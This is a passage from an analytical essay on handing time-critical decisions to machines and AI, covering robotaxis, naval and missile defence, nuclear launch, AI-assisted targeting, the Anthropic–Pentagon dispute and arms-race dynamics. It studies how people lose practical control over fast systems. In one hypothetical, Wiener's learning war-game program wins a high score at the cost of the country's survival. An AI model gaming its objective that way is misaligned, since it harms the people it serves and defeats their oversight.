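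This failure happened because requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. If 1,000 cars sent a request in the same minute and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could clear 140 requests a minute, and the last car would wait about seven minutes. This would happen even if every question were easy and no single answer were especially urgent. The problem would not appear on a normal day, because the requests come at different times.

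Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dead signals with fewer requests for confirmation. That is probably the right decision, but a strict reading of the speed criterion doesn't support it, because a person can judge a dead traffic light in a few seconds while the car stands still. Waymo moved the decision to the cars because it could not staff for the worst hour of the year and because the cars' earlier decisions had usually been right.

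### Who is liable

The law mostly follows the division between supervised and driverless cars. In the United States, where states largely determine liability for accidents, the person in the driver's seat of a Level 2 car remains responsible for driving it. The operator in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family.

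A manufacturer can share the blame if its design encouraged the driver's mistake. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had looked down for a dropped phone. It held the driver responsible for the other 67% and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict suggests that telling drivers to pay attention doesn't always protect a company from liability if its product makes inattention easy.

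When a car has no driver, claims normally go to the company that runs it or to its manufacturer. Traffic offences were harder to deal with because the police had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue the company a notice that its car broke the rules, and the company must pass the notice on to the state's vehicle regulator.

European countries have written some of these answers into law. In Germany, the registered keeper of a vehicle is liable for the harm it causes whether or not anyone was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, will protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives while an approved system is in control. Responsibility will pass to the company that obtained the approval. The person will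 become responsible again when the notice period of a takeover request ends, so the length of that period also determines who is responsible for a crash. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by faulty driving software can claim from its maker without proving negligence.

Regulators are also starting to assume that nobody on board could take over. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a June 2026 proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars. Without a pedal, a passenger who sees a danger the car has missed can't brake, even with several seconds to spare. The change may still be sensible, because an untrained passenger who stamps on a brake can cause a crash as well as prevent one. But it removes human control over slow decisions as well as fast ones,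 so only the cars' safety record can justify it.

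## Missile defence and nuclear launch

The crew of a warship may have as little time to react as a driver, because an enemy has chosen a weapon that gives them almost none. Navies have let guns fire at incoming missiles without human approval since around 1980, and few people object. A leader deciding whether to answer a nuclear attack may have only minutes, yet governments insist that a person decide. The permissive claim, that people being too slow is enough to justify delegation, does not easily explain why governments treat these two decisions so differently.

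### Ships and close-in guns

An anti-ship missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile at a height of 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in just over 90 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, slightly slower than sound, or in 40 seconds if it flies at 700 metres per second.

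The last defence on many ships is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires up to 75 rounds a second but reaches only about 1.5 kilometres. A slower missile crosses that distance in five seconds and a faster one in about two. In that time the gun must aim, fire, compare its bullets' path with the missile's and correct its aim. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, the Phalanx finds and shoots at targets by itself, but the crew can order it to stop.

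Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radar to long-range interceptor missiles. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes Aegis's four modes in *Army of None* (2018).

| Mode | What Aegis does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks targets | Controls each engagement directly |
| Semi-Auto | Automates part of the engagement | Decides whether to fire |
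| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Must still act before anything fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at anything that meets criteria set beforehand | Can stop it |

Only Auto-Special delegates the decision to fire. It puts the crew on the loop, at about level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The captain decides when to switch it on and which kinds of threat it covers, for example by speed, height and direction.

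An alert officer could probably approve a shot at one slow missile within 90 seconds. But if eight missiles appear together and each approval takes 15 seconds, the officer needs 120 seconds, so some missiles arrive before anyone has approved a shot at them. The interceptors also need time to fly out. Aegis therefore has both a throughput problem and a response-time problem, while with the Phalanx even a single missile leaves no time for approval.

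Both people and machines have made serious mistakes in air and missile defence. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain authorised the shot. In February 1991 a Phalanx gun in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

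### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it.

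One exemption from this senior review is close to the speed criterion. It covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons whose purpose is "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A ship's crew cannot approve each shot in such attacks because there is too little time to respond ("time-critical") or there are too many targets to handle at once ("saturation").

Speed is only one of the conditions. An operator must also supervise the weapon, its targets must be objects rather than people, and it must defend a staffed base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. A weapon that meets all these conditions skips the senior review but still needs testing and ordinary approval.

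The directive does not limit autonomous weapons to decisions that are too fast for people. As War on the Rocks points out, it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon could approve one that attacks targets its commanders had days to consider. A separate exemption, for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, has no condition about time. The review may not have been much of an obstacle either. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of it for urgent military need.

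The exemption dates from 2012, when it covered only the defence of crewed bases and platforms. The 2023 version extended it to networked defence, where the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects. It may soon change again, because President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 wording presumably still applies.

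The update also has to deal with vague terms, because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, worries more about the haste. In a letter to the defence secretary, he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might trick a hastily introduced weapon into firing on its own side.

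### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board. The British inquiry found that the aircraft's flight path was changing, so the system would probably have reclassified it if the crew had waited.

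On 2 April a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. In Scharre's account, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without an order to fire.

The British inquiry reported that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered typical threats but did little to help crews recognise a false alarm. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a very low rate of misidentification was dangerous in those conditions. The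 board recommended giving operators more control.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for many years, also blamed uncritical trust in the automation. He doubted that supervision would be easy to improve, because crews have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and then decide within a minute.

In the Tornado case, a person was in the loop and had time to answer. Under the speed criterion, this would have counted as a human decision, although the crew largely accepted the machine's classification. The Army had also prepared for a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once, and kept the same procedures when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. If a rule permits automatic fire during a saturation attack, someone still has to check that such an attack is happening.

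### Minutes to decide on nuclear launch

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than half that time. Satellites detect a launch almost at once, but officers need several minutes to assess the warning and reach the president, and the armed forces need several more to carry out an order. By most estimates, the president has about ten minutes or less to decide. In his memoirs, Ronald Reagan complained that he would have had only six minutes.

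Six minutes may not be long enough to find out whether an attack is real, even if it is long enough to choose an option from a list. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

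Petrov may not have prevented a war by himself, since he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But he used his general knowledge of how wars start to question what the sensors showed, which a simple automatic rule would not have done.

His reasoning about the number of missiles would not have helped in November 1979, when a training program put a simulated mass attack on the screens at US air-defence headquarters. Officers instead checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing.

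False alarms are likely to outnumber real attacks by a wide margin. Suppose a warning system raises one serious false alarm every ten years, and a real surprise attack happens once every thousand years. There would then be 100 false alarms for every real attack. A machine that retaliated on each alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake within about a decade.

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Neither statement included a way to check compliance, and Biden and Xi did not rule out AI in the early-warning systems that inform the decision. If such a system reports an attack as certain when a president has six minutes left to decide, the president may do little more than accept that assessment.

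US law is weaker than these statements might suggest. In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but this policy does not create an offence. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a stronger proposal that a Senate committee approved in June 2026. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but would not ban AI from choosing the targets. Liang considered its path through Congress uncertain. Trump has said publicly that AI should not make lethal decisions (Good Morning America, 2026), but a later president could disagree.

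### The argument for automated retaliation

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the US nuclear strategy specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue for more automation. Nuclear deterrence works only if an attacker expects retaliation. New missiles that are faster or harder to detect may leave the president too little time to order it, and an enemy might then hope to destroy the leadership or its communications before any order goes out. Lowther and McGiffin propose an AI system that would detect an attack and carry out responses the president had chosen in advance, so that an enemy would gain nothing by striking quickly.

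The Soviet Union finished building a nuclear command system called Perimeter in the mid-1980s. According to former Soviet officers, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who still had to act for a launch to happen.

Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait to see whether a warning is real. This is a better argument for automation than the argument that people are slow, because the machine gives the person more time.

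Submarines provide the same benefit with much less risk. They carry roughly half of the deployed US warheads, and an enemy cannot reliably find submarines at sea. A president can therefore wait for confirmation that bombs have fallen and still respond. Britain's nuclear deterrent depends entirely on submarines. Each prime minister decides in advance what they should do if an attack has wiped out the government, and writes the instructions in sealed letters to the captains, whose crews would carry them out.

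Automated retaliation also depends on sensors that an enemy might deceive and that nobody can test against a real nuclear attack. If two rival states both automated retaliation, a false alarm could escalate before anyone stepped in.

The deepest disagreement is over whether a person should be able to refuse to launch. The threat of automated retaliation is useful because it can deter an attack if the enemy believes it. Once deterrence has failed, carrying out the threat would kill millions of people and might save nobody. An enemy may hope that a human leader will hold back at that point, and Lowther and McGiffin want to remove that hope. But if the alarm is false, a leader who holds back prevents a catastrophe. Where submarines already make retaliation likely, automation adds little to deterrence, so the danger of a false alarm seems reason enough to keep a person in charge. A country with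 a few vulnerable missiles and no submarines would have a stronger case for automation, but it would probably also have worse sensors, which would make false alarms more likely.

### Why the same argument gives different answers

The two decisions differ in several ways besides the length of the deadline.

| | Close-in missile defence | Nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An object flying towards the ship | Military sites and cities, with the people in and around them |
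| Scale of a mistake | Usually wasted ammunition, at worst an aircraft or a nearby ship | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Reversibility | The crew can stop the gun, but not bullets already in the air | Nobody can recall a ballistic missile |
| Cost of waiting | The ship may sink within seconds | Some land-based missiles may be lost, but submarines survive |

As with emergency braking, automatic action is better than waiting only if it prevents more harm in real emergencies than it causes in false alarms. A Phalanx can meet this condition even with many false alarms, because a needless burst over an empty sea does little harm. In the nuclear example above, with 100 false alarms for each real one, immediate retaliation would have to prevent more than 100 times the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, which it could not do.

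The harm caused by waiting matters most in the case for letting AI decide, because governments can change it. No navy can make a ship safe to leave undefended for ten minutes, but a country can build its nuclear forces to survive a delay. People have years to decide whether the deadline should exist, as they do with the rules of a stock exchange. If a leader has only six minutes to respond, that is partly because of earlier choices about where to put the missiles.

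The type of target matters too, but only if the machine identifies it correctly. The Patriot crews thought they were shooting at missiles. Limiting targets to objects, as the directive does, would not have protected the airmen, because the system had mistaken their aircraft for missiles, which it was supposed to destroy.

### Approving targets in seconds

In AI-assisted targeting, software searches through intelligence and suggests what or whom to attack, and a person approves the strike. This is nominally level 4 or 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with the person in the loop, but the approval may be very quick even when nobody is under attack.

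The best-known figures come from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli magazine *+972*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would be on the list by mistake, and checking that each target was male would catch only the mistakes involving women.

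The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. No outside body seems to have established which account is right.

If the officers' account is accurate, the need to respond quickly cannot justify the haste. They said the army often struck men at home at night, when it would usually have had hours to check who they were. The pressure to hurry came from commanders who wanted more targets. Longer checks would have required fewer strikes or more analysts.

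The pace of the US war against Iran in 2026 has raised similar concerns. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Anthropic's Claude was among the AI tools that sorted intelligence to suggest targets. General Michael Kurilla, who used to command US forces in the region, said they had built a system that could handle more than 1,000 targets a day.

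People could have reviewed strikes carefully at this rate. If each target needs ten minutes of review, seven people working at any one time could check 1,000 a day. If each needs an hour, 42 could do it, which is not many for the US military. Planners had probably also examined many of the targets before the war began. But qualified reviewers may be scarce, and AI makes it tempting to employ fewer of them. Using AI, about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps reportedly matched the output of the targeting staff of some 2,000 employed in the 2003 Iraq war. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* suggests that AI could bring similar gains to other military work, such as the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions, where people plainly have time to decide.

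The US military says people remain in charge. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This claim is hard to reconcile with Aegis in Auto-Special or a Phalanx in automatic mode, where a person can only stop the weapon. For this reason, an article in War on the Rocks proposes dropping talk of loops and emphasising the human judgement that authorises force before anyone deploys a weapon.

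In February 2026 a US strike hit an elementary school in Iran. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed. When Lyngaas wrote in May, the Pentagon was still investigating and nobody had established whether AI had contributed. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected investigators to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any produced by AI. A commander who has only seconds to approve a target can hardly know where the intelligence came from.

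David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the chain of decisions that leads to a strike and AI controlling it. That is the right distinction, but AI can still control the chain even when a person approves each strike. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may drive human decisions rather than support them.

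The speed criterion handles this case poorly. It correctly leaves the decision to a person, because there is time, but it does not require the person to use that time. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap, since it governs weapons and contains little about software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. A House committee has proposed a narrower change, which would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

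### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Response time was also part of a public dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's contracts had never allowed its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use.

*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States that Claude could help to stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a defence official's account of a similar exchange about a nuclear missile, which it dated to January. The official claimed that Amodei had in effect told the Pentagon to call Anthropic to work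 it out, which would be absurd with minutes or seconds left. Anthropic denies this account, according to We Got This Covered's *Pentagon accuses Anthropic CEO of a ‘God Complex’*.

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes the version Michael later gave on a podcast. He imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at, while an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would target an attacking object in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones while soldiers sleep on their base.

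Michael says Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He rejected this approach because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks.

Anthropic's public case was about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons would need proper oversight, because they could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei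 was not categorically opposed to autonomous weapons and thought Congress should set the limits, because a private company could not keep deciding such matters.

Amodei was therefore questioning the timeliness premise, that a timely answer from a machine is better than a late one from a person. Michael's examples do not answer this objection, because he assumes in them that the machine would hit the right target. They also do not show why missile defence would need a language model. Aegis has intercepted missiles without one, and a general-purpose model that is good at analysing documents may not be good at intercepting missiles. However, models can become more reliable, so an objection based on their unreliability may not last.

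The examples also support much less than the Pentagon asked for. Almost everyone, apparently including Anthropic, accepts automatic defence against an incoming missile, but permission for any lawful use would also cover autonomous attacks that are not urgent. Michael had a practical point about exceptions, since no commander wants to negotiate with a supplier during a war. The two sides could have addressed this by agreeing in advance on a general exception for urgent defence, much like the one in Directive 3000.09.

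Hours before a Pentagon deadline, Anthropic said it could not accept the department's "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from defence work, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. The Pentagon and Anthropic were still in court in May.

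### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text. The governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

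Many governments want the rules to require meaningful human control, so that a weapon's behaviour reflects human reasons and someone who understands the weapon is responsible for it. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It wants other autonomous weapons to be supervised by people and limited in what they can target, where they can operate and for how long. The Phalanx could probably satisfy these rules, because it shoots at incoming missiles close to the ship while a crew watches. A drone that hunts soldiers by itself would violate the proposed ban on targeting people, even if it had to act too quickly for a person to decide.

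## How speed counts against delegation

Under the permissive claim, human slowness is a reason to delegate, but it is also a reason not to, because people who are too slow to make a machine's decisions are usually also too slow to correct them. A gun like the Phalanx fires for a few seconds at objects close to the ship, but most fast machines keep acting for much longer.

### Wiener's argument

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that people can always control a machine because they built it. His argument has five steps.

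1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people, so they can outdo people without being more intelligent.
2. People can perhaps come to understand anything that a machine of theirs does, but not necessarily in less time than the machine takes to do it.
3. Their criticism of the machine may therefore be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".
4. To stop a machine in time, people need information as well as a switch, and a machine that outpaces them leaves them without the information.
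5. Anyone who starts a machine whose action is fast and irrevocable should therefore be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

The fourth step explains how people can have control on paper but not in practice. Wiener compares them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel where their legs are. An operator with a working off switch similarly lacks control if they have no way to know when to use it.

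In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time during those six months. The danger comes from the factory working faster than he can find out that nobody is buying the bottles.

This argument does not count against every fast machine. An airbag deploys quickly and its deployment cannot be undone, but its purpose is simple, engineers can test it thousands of times, and it acts only once. Wiener was more worried about machines that learn. Draughts programs of his day could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, using tactics nobody had foreseen. He expected that a similar program might one day decide when to start a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, and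 if their scoring differed from what the country wanted, it might achieve a high score at the cost of the country's survival.

### The cost of slow correction

The harm a faulty system does before anyone stops it is roughly

harm = errors per second × harm per error × seconds until someone stops it

Suppose a clerk misunderstands a new rule and wrongly pays out a £50 refund 12 times an hour. If a supervisor notices after an hour, the company has lost £600. A program with the same mistake makes two wrong payments a second. After an hour it has made 7,200, and the company has lost £360,000. To keep the loss to £600, the supervisor would have to stop the program within six seconds. The supervisor could press a button in that time, but could not notice that some ordinary-looking payments were wrong.

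A misread rule is likely to affect more payments when the program makes them than when 600 clerks make the same number. The clerks would rarely all misread the rule in the same way, and one of them would probably ask about it.

The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, so it is no use when the first error does nearly all the damage, as a mistaken nuclear launch would. It is also of little use for an airbag, which has no second error to prevent. Speed counts most heavily against delegation when a machine makes a long series of decisions and people learn the results late.

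In such a series, a person who is too slow to approve each action may still be quick enough to stop the next one. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this role the human as fail-safe. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not prevent the deaths of three allied airmen, but they regained control once they saw the system was not working properly. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous weapon with a similar fault could have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of ammunition.

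### Advising and acting

In a contest, a side that stops waiting for human approval responds sooner, which leaves its rival less time. The rival's people may now be too slow for decisions they used to have time to make. Under the permissive claim, the rival can then automate too, which leaves the first side less time. Each step applies the claim correctly, but the two sides have created the shortage of time that justifies it.

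The same pressure affects AI systems that only give advice. Their owners could keep a person in charge of every action, but they have a reason not to in any domain with high stakes, opponents and little time. Besides trading and war, these domains may include fraud detection and running a company.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, explains the pressure with Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, a better algorithm can never make the whole process more than twice as fast.

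Suppose an AI system takes ten seconds to analyse a situation and a person takes another ten to approve its advice. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a later version needs a tenth of a second, removing the person makes it 101 times as fast. The benefit of removing people therefore grows as AI improves, even if people do their job as well as before. Gwern adds that the gain in speed may justify using an AI that is worse than the person in other respects.

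Chess shows how a human adviser can stop being useful. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* describes teams of people and computers as the world's best chess players and recommends similar teams in war. But it says in a footnote that a person adds nothing when players have only 30 to 60 seconds to move, and it predicts that this limit will lengthen as computers improve. According to Gwern, this had already happened in slower games. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, and people now mostly prepare their programs' opening moves.

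Gwern also argues that systems that act will learn better because they can choose what data to collect. Laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but Gwern expects the pressure to remain.

### A race between automated forces

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a conflict as quickly as algorithms moved prices in the Flash Crash. Rivals keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test how two opposing systems will react to each other. If one side's drone strays over a border, the other side's system may treat it as an attack and fire. The first side's system may then fire back before either government knows anything has happened.

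People can also follow instructions that are hard to write into a program. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre gave the example of telling soldiers to defend themselves without starting a war. The soldiers may not know exactly what that means, but they can use their judgement.

Nobody has yet seen a flash war, so the argument depends heavily on the comparison with markets. War is worse in one respect, because no outside authority can halt it, as one can in a market. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, adds that a war would also be harder to end if forces acted faster than their leaders could decide.

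He describes the competition as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions.

A simple game shows why two states might both automate against their own interests. Each state chooses either to require human approval before its forces fire or to automate the decision. If only one automates, it gains 5 points from being faster and the other loses 5. Each state also loses 2 points for every automated force on either side, because that force might start a war by accident. If both automate, each state loses another 2 points because their machines react to each other without a person in between.

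| | B requires approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A requires approval | A 0, B 0 | A −7, B +3 |
| A automates | A +3, B −7 | A −6, B −6 |

A does better by automating whether B requires approval (3 instead of 0) or automates (−6 instead of −7). B faces the same choice, so both automate, and each ends up 6 points worse off than if both had required approval.

The result depends on the numbers. If the reactions between the two forces lowered each state's score by 4 points instead of 2, both would score −8 when both automate, and a state whose rival had automated would do better to keep its people in charge. If a single automated force lowered each state's score by 6 points, neither would want to automate even if the other did not. Countries with submarines are probably in this position on nuclear retaliation, because they gain little from responding faster. Fear of accidents can therefore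 stop the race, but only if governments recognise the danger and it outweighs the advantage of speed.

The two states could also agree to require approval, but each would gain 3 points by breaking the agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell whether a drone's software will wait for a person's approval once a war begins.

States can also race to adopt AI before their rivals do. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". He also said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. He was talking about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not how quickly it decides. But a military that adopts AI hastily may not test it enough, which makes accidents more likely.

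### Whether fear of losses will slow the race

A sceptic might reply that people with money at stake will ask AI for advice on important decisions but are too cautious to let it make them. A restaurant can let a machine cook burgers, because the job is fully specified and the owner can rehire a cook if the machine fails. A machine that chose the company's strategy might lose hundreds of millions before anyone noticed the mistake. Shareholders could then hold the directors responsible for leaving the decision to a machine, and insurers might refuse to pay.

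Trading is a counterexample, since firms let algorithms make decisions that can ruin them, as Knight Capital learned in 2012. The sceptic can answer that most trading programs are fairly simple and that firms constrain them with separate limits and human supervisors. That is true of well-run firms, but those safeguards failed at Knight.

Firms' experience in other fields supports both sides. Zillow, a US property company, relied heavily on pricing software to buy houses, although houses don't need to be priced in milliseconds. It closed its house-buying business in 2021 after writing down the value of its houses by about $300 million in a single quarter. Robotaxi companies have taken on the driving even though injured people will normally claim against them, but General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi business after an accident and its aftermath. In late 2025 several US insurers asked regulators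 to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

These cases suggest that fear of losses slows delegation but does not reliably prevent it. Zillow and General Motors handed decisions over to AI and withdrew after things had gone wrong. A company may also never make a single big decision to put AI in charge, because it can give an AI system a little more responsibility after each success, as it would with a junior employee.

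Fear of accidents restrains delegation least where slowness is also dangerous. A market maker that fears software faults still has to automate or leave the market. Armed forces accept accidents that a company's insurers would not. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

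### Cyber defence

Computer security is a good test of these arguments in 2026, because people already use AI to find software flaws and no one can make attackers wait. Once a flaw becomes public, defenders have to install a fix before attackers work out how to exploit it. The fix can help attackers by showing them which part of the program was faulty.

In October 2026 this race involved PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave half-finished data that PHP would later treat as valid.

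Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working attacks. Leaving the bugs unfixed may have been a reasonable decision at the time, but better tools for finding attacks made it dangerous.

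Preparing the fixes took months. According to *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026), the PHP Foundation attributed the delay in fixing one flaw partly to a shortage of specialists and partly to making decisions by consensus. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors, one of whom has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. Whittaker adds that reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. This is a throughput problem, so more staff would help, and the team could use AI to check reports without letting it decide what to fix.

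Secrecy protected most websites while the work went on. The developers gave the fixes to the largest web hosts before announcing them. Then identifiers for the flaws leaked, and the project brought the public release forward by a day to 21 October. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reported that the security team told users a day ahead when to expect the release but withheld the details. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) recounts that a developer published the code at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep.

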